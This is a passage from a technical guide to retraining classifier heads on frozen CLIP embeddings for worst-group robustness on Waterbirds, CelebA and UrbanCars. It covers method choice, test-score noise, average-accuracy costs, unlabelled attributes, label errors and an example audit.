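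Zaazou and Thomas use this structure to train the encoder itself. They paste each object onto many backgrounds, average the resulting embeddings, and train the encoder to give the object nearly that average embedding on any background. They then fit an ordinary linear head. On the usual Waterbirds training set, this method did only slightly better than DFR. But its worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when the training and validation sets contained no birds on the wrong background, where DFR would have no rare images to use. About 50 cut-out objects were enough for nearly the full benefit.

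Their baselines include last-layer retraining, weight averaging and other methods that change the embeddings, but they don't name contrastive adapters among them. It is therefore still unclear how a contrastive adapter would compare with DFR on SigLIP 2.

### Choosing between them

A group-balanced head offers the best trade-off between accuracy and resources when the rarest group has at least a hundred labelled images, especially with an encoder like ViT-L/14. It is also the obvious choice when there is no large training set with class labels. Fitting the head takes so little time that it is worth doing even if one later chooses another method.

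When a large training set has class labels but only a small sample has group labels, a linear head with inferred groups is a better next step than a contrastive adapter. It uses the same kinds of labels and did at least as well on Waterbirds and CelebA in the published comparisons. WiSE-FT is also worth trying because it only requires averaging two heads.

An adapter makes sense when several well-fitted linear heads level off at about the same low accuracy, or when there are many classes. It needs only final embeddings, so it also works with a commercial service that doesn't give access to the encoder. An ordinary adapter is the better first choice when the groups are similar in size. A contrastive adapter is worth the longer training when some groups are rare and training on the inferred groups doesn't produce a good linear head.

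Tuning the projection layer requires access to the features before it. A linear head fitted to those features can express the same classifiers with far fewer weights, so it can be tried first. If the data has no examples of the rare groups but outlines of the objects are available, retraining the encoder on images with pasted backgrounds may be worth the much greater computation.

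## Checking the retrained classifier before use

A new head can score well in validation and still fail in use. The checks below need the stored embeddings and a group-labelled test set that was not used to fit the head or choose its settings.

### Noise in the test score

*SAGE* (2026) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) both list only 180 blond men in CelebA's test set and 642 waterbirds on each background in the Waterbirds test set, where landbirds are much more common.

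If a head classifies 88% of the blond men correctly, the standard error from the earlier formula is 2.4 points, and the 95% interval is about 83% to 93%. For 90% accuracy on 642 waterbirds, the standard error is 1.2 points and the interval is about 88% to 92%.

The ± figures in published tables usually leave out the noise that comes from having a limited number of test examples. For DFR on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9% ± 0.2, where 0.2 is the standard deviation over five runs. All five runs used the same test birds, so this figure measures only the variation between runs. The standard error from having only 642 birds is about 1.0 point, five times as large.

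The next table applies this to some differences in worst-group accuracy. The scores come from Kirichenko and colleagues, except those involving PPA, which come from Zhu and colleagues. The margins are based on the assumptions that the worst group was blond men or one of the waterbird groups, and that the two classifiers' errors were independent.

| Comparison | Dataset | Difference | Images | 95% margin |
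|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR over ERM | CelebA | 41.4 points | 75 | ±8.7 |
| PPA over DFR, ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 4.8 points | 9 | ±6.7 |
| Group DRO over DFR | CelebA | 0.6 points | 1 | ±6.6 |
| PPA over DFR, CLIP ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 11.1 points | 71 | ±4.4 |
| DFR over PPA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 2.5 points | 16 | ±3.5 |
| DFR over Group DRO | Waterbirds | 1.5 points | 10 | ±2.9 |

Only two of the six differences exceed their margins. The margins are somewhat too wide, because two heads tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones. The comparison described earlier avoids this problem by using only the images that exactly one head gets right. If two heads disagree on 15 of the 180 blond men, the smallest split significant at the 5% level is 12 to 3, a difference of 5 points. If they disagree on 40 of 642 waterbirds, the smallest is 27 to 13, a difference of 2.2 points. Differences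 of one or two points on either benchmark are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

One can draw 180 men at random from the 180 in the test set, with repeats allowed, and compare the two heads again. If their ranking reverses in many of 1,000 such draws, the test set is too small to rank them. A new task needs about 450 test images from the rarest group to narrow the interval to ±3 points at 88% accuracy.

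### The cost in average accuracy

The average that most of these papers report is

$$\bar A=\sum_g \beta_g A_g$$

where *A*<sub>g</sub> is the test accuracy in group *g* and β<sub>g</sub> is that group's share of the training set. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images. When DFR raised their accuracy by 41.4 points, it therefore added only about 0.35 points to the average. But the average fell by 4.0 points, so accuracy on everyone else must have dropped by about 4.4 points.

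On 10,000 new portraits with the same mix of groups as the training set, the ERM head would make about 470 mistakes and the DFR head about 870. The DFR head would make 35 fewer mistakes on the 85 blond men but 435 more on everyone else. Replacing the ERM head is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake on a blond man matters more than about 12 times as much as a mistake on anyone else.

Which classifier makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how common each group is. If the other groups keep their relative sizes, DFR makes fewer once blond men exceed about 10% of the images, more than ten times their share in training. A wildlife camera that stays at one lake will probably keep photographing mostly waterbirds on water, so using the background may be reasonable. If the operator plans to move the camera to a forest, relying on the background can cause mistakes. There can also be reasons to reduce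 mistakes on a small group even if the total rises, for example when its members would bear nearly all the mistakes of a system that affects them.

Retraining doesn't always lower average accuracy. Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining generally had about the same average accuracy as ERM, even when they varied the group balance of the held-out data. Zhu and colleagues' DFR heads on CLIP often had higher average accuracy than the zero-shot classifier. However, an ordinary trained head is a fairer baseline for measuring any loss in accuracy, because it is what one would use if average accuracy were the only goal.

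It also matters which average a paper reports. The group accuracies that Yang and colleagues give for zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 on Waterbirds average 90.7% when weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, but 70.5% when every test image counts equally. The test set has far more birds on mismatched backgrounds than the training set, so a plain test average makes a robust head look better. Neither average predicts accuracy in use unless the mix of groups in deployment is similar, so the useful figure weights each group by its expected share in deployment.

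Averaging the weights of the old and new heads, as WiSE-FT does, gives a range of intermediate heads to choose from. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) rescales each class's scores after training and compares methods by the trade-offs they can reach between average and worst-group accuracy. If the rescaled old head matches the new head on both measures, retraining had no benefit over rescaling.

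### Attributes nobody labelled

Balancing hair colour against gender does not balance it against age or skin tone, and can even create a new correlation. Men make up about 6% of the blond images in CelebA's training set but 50% in a balanced set, so any other trait that distinguishes the blond men becomes much more common in the blond class.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of blond men are over 50, compared with 30% of other men and 20% of all women. In the original data, 23% of blond people and 25% of dark-haired people are over 50, so age hardly predicts hair colour. Balancing the data by gender raises the share among blond people to 45% and leaves the share among dark-haired people at 25%. A last layer retrained on the balanced data can then improve its accuracy on that data by using age.

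Balancing can also hurt a group without creating any new correlation. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which several cues agree with the class independently of one another. A cue that agrees with the class in a share ρ of the training images adds ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to the score when it points to the right class and subtracts the same amount when it points to the wrong one.

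For illustration, let the bird feature be right in 85% of images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 90%. Their contributions are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20. Balancing on the background reduces its contribution to zero. For images whose bird feature is right, the scores for the correct class are:

| Image | Before balancing | After balancing on background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the class | 6.88 | 3.93 |
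| Only the background is wrong | 0.99 | 3.93 |
| Only the watermark is wrong | 2.48 | −0.46 |
| Both are wrong | −3.41 | −0.46 |

The head now misclassifies images where only the watermark points to the wrong class. The weight on the watermark has not changed, but the background no longer outweighs it. The lowest score has still risen, and Alavi proves that in this model the lowest score over all combinations of cues never falls as more cues are neutralised. The proof assumes independent cues, so it doesn't cover the age example.

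Alavi tested the prediction with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using photographs of birds in which the background and a watermark were both spurious cues. Randomly replacing the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds where only the watermark was wrong. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds where only the background was wrong. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds and to 85.8% with random watermarks. It reached 98.2% when both cues were randomised.

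Alavi also repeated the test with CLIP ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned and with only a new linear head, and all the average changes had the predicted sign. The linear-head result is the most direct evidence that the effect occurs with heads on frozen CLIP. It comes from edited images rather than group-balanced subsets, but both remove the link between background and class.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many methods reduce reliance on one cue while increasing it on another. Their UrbanCars dataset contains images of urban cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background, beside an urban object, such as a fireplug, or a country object, such as a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both match in about 90%.

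Worst-group accuracy mainly reflects images where both the background and the object cues are misleading, so Li and colleagues recommend also measuring how much accuracy drops when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. If retraining has merely switched the head from one cue to the other, accuracy will drop less than before when the old cue is misleading and more when the new one is.

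With labels for both cues, one can balance all eight groups. In Alavi's tests, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 86.9%. But only 0.25% of the training images, about ten per car type, have two cues that both mismatch the car. Each additional binary attribute also doubles the number of groups.

Accuracy on each of these groups is also hard to measure because the groups are small. The UrbanCars test set has 500 images, according to the supplement to the published paper, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), so each of the eight groups has about 62. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% in every group would typically show a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, because the lowest of eight noisy scores is usually below the true accuracy.

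Some cues are hard to guess in advance. Li and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's carton images carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to every test image, the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fell by 26.7 points overall but rose by 40 points on cartons. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 4.4 points overall and gained 12 on cartons. That gain is only about six images, since ImageNet has 50 test images per class, and CLIP's average probability for "carton" on these images rose by just 1.75 points. Versions of CLIP trained on the public LAION image collections showed larger effects, which are better evidence that web-trained models learn the watermark.

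A practical way to start looking for such cues is to split the test results by labels that are already available, such as CelebA's 40 attributes. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) forms groups from blond hair and attributes other than gender, and reports that ERM generally does worst on the group that is smallest in training. Many of these groups will be tiny, and with 38 attributes to check besides blond hair and gender, some will look bad by chance. A suspicious result therefore needs confirming on new images.

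One can also edit a suspected cue, for example by replacing the background, and measure how much the head's score changes, which is better than only counting changed answers. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network relied on eight cues at once, and changing one rarely altered its answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight.

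### Errors in the group labels

Even a few wrong group labels can undo much of the balancing. Suppose a share *m* of a class's images have a mismatched background, and annotators record the wrong background in a share *p* of all images. The share labelled as mismatched is *m*′ = (1 − *p*)*m* + *p*(1 − *m*). After balancing on these labels, the share of the class that really is mismatched is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{(1-p)\,m}{m'}+\frac{p\,m}{1-m'}\right)$$

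Errors in the group labels make balancing less effective, as follows from a result in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024). When 5% of the images are mismatched (*m* = 5%), balancing with correct labels raises their share to the intended 50%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the share reaches only 25%, because half of the images labelled as mismatched are not. It reaches 16% with 10% of the labels wrong and 9% with 20% wrong. With 50% wrong, the labels are random and the share stays at 5%.

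Stromberg and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with symmetric groups, subsampling and loss weighting lose the same worst-group accuracy as errors in the group labels increase, until both are no better than ERM. They also added random errors to the group labels of real datasets. On CelebA, the methods that used gender labels did much worse. On Waterbirds, the results hardly changed because the backgrounds in its usual validation set are already balanced. A good Waterbirds result therefore does not show that a method tolerates wrong group labels.

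RAD-UW, a method from Stromberg and colleagues, infers which images are rare instead of using group labels. It fits a first head with a strong l1 penalty, so that the head uses little more than the spurious cue, and then gives extra weight to the images this head misclassifies. On CelebA, it did better than the methods that use gender labels once 10% of those labels were wrong. However, the encoders were trained on the task rather than frozen CLIP models, and Stromberg and colleagues chose all the settings on correctly labelled images. In practice, the same annotators would probably have labelled those images too, so those labels could also be wrong.

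It is unclear how common such errors are. Stromberg and colleagues cite work that found error rates of up to 40% in human labels for image classes, and expect group labels to be similarly unreliable. That seems too pessimistic for an obvious attribute such as a water background, but could be realistic for subtle ones.

Wrong class labels are a separate problem, which inferring the groups can make worse. If someone labels a landbird as a waterbird, a good first head will predict landbird, and the second head's training will give the mislabelled image extra weight. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) tries to correct class labels using the labels of similar embeddings before retraining the last layer. With CLIP, this could introduce new label errors, since the nearest neighbours of a waterbird in a forest may be landbirds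 in forests. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also addresses the two problems together, and how to solve them is still an open question.

Errors in the test labels can hide poor accuracy on a rare group. Suppose a head correctly classifies 30% of blond men and 90% of blond women, and annotators record the wrong gender for 5% of the blond people in the CelebA test set. The group labelled as blond men would contain 171 men and 124 women, and its measured accuracy would be 55% rather than 30%. The rare group's test images therefore need the same second check as the images used for fitting.

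### What CelebA's labels can measure

CelebA's gender label has two values, based on how people look in photographs. It can show whether a classifier does worse on people annotators saw as men than on those they saw as women, but not how well it works for people who fit neither category or whose gender differs from how the annotators saw it. The photographs are also of celebrities, and the hair, make-up and lighting in them may differ from those in the photographs the classifier will be used on.

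Hair colour labels are partly a matter of opinion. The "not blond" class includes grey hair and bald heads, and people disagree about where dark blond ends and light brown begins. Small differences in opinion could have a large effect on the worst group, blond men. The test set has 7,535 men labelled as not blond and 180 labelled as blond. If annotators had wrongly labelled 0.5% of non-blond men as blond, about 38 of those 180 labels would be mistakes, and a perfect classifier would score 79% on this group.

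The best CLIP heads score about 91%, so either at most about 9% of the labels are wrong or the heads have learned to make the same mistakes as the annotators. In both cases, the last few points before 100% probably have more to do with the annotators than with gender bias. For attributes such as narrow eyes, one of the 29 that Dai and Joshi studied, the score may only measure agreement with the annotators.

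### Other uses of the same embeddings

Replacing the head changes only that classifier's predictions. The image embeddings stay the same, and so do the results of other systems that use them, such as image search, zero-shot classifiers and other heads fitted to them. For example, an image search ranks images by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. If a search for "waterbird" ranked gulls at sea above gulls in forests before the head was replaced, it still does.

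CLIP has many such biases. *From What to How* (2025) examines the internal components that contribute unusually strongly to CLIP's confident ImageNet predictions, and finds more than 220 failure cases, including spurious visual cues, text in the image, and class names with two meanings, such as "crane". Zero-shot CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous names and text in images. A new head doesn't depend on the class names, so it could avoid the ambiguity, but only for the task it was trained on.

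The encoder's part in the problem is also hard to isolate. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that no single layer is responsible for spurious cues in the vision models it tests, which do not include CLIP. Earlier layers mostly help encode the cue, while later ones lose information about the core feature.

Each use of the embeddings therefore needs its own test. For search, one can query the Waterbirds test images for "waterbird". The set has 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water, so if the background had no influence, about half of the waterbirds in the top 100 results would be on land. Finding only 15 on land would show that the search strongly favors water backgrounds. Correcting this requires changing the embeddings or the query, for instance by fine-tuning CLIP as Yang and colleagues do.

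### An example audit

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a hair-colour classifier on frozen CLIP, first with its original head and then with one trained on data balanced by gender. The test set has 400 blond men.

| Check | Old head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blond men | 42.0% | 87.0% (±3.3) |
| Average accuracy, weighted by expected use | 96.0% | 92.2% |
| Mistakes per 10,000 images in expected use | 400 | 780 |
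| Accuracy on 150 dark- or grey-haired people over 60 | 94.0% | 79.3% (±6.5) |
| Wrong gender labels among 200 "blond men" used for fitting | – | 12 |
| Men in the top 100 search results for "blond person" | 9 | 9 |

The gain on blond men is far too large to be noise. Whether it justifies nearly twice as many mistakes depends on how serious the mistakes are, which the owner of the system should decide before seeing the scores. The 12 wrong gender labels are easy to correct, and refitting the head afterwards takes seconds.

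The result for older people is more serious. Their accuracy fell by almost 15 points, perhaps because the new head misclassifies grey hair as blond. The drop has little effect on the average because older people are a small part of the test set. The next step would be to label age in the fitting images, balance on both attributes, and repeat the audit on new images of older people. Replacing the head won't change the search results, so they need separate work.
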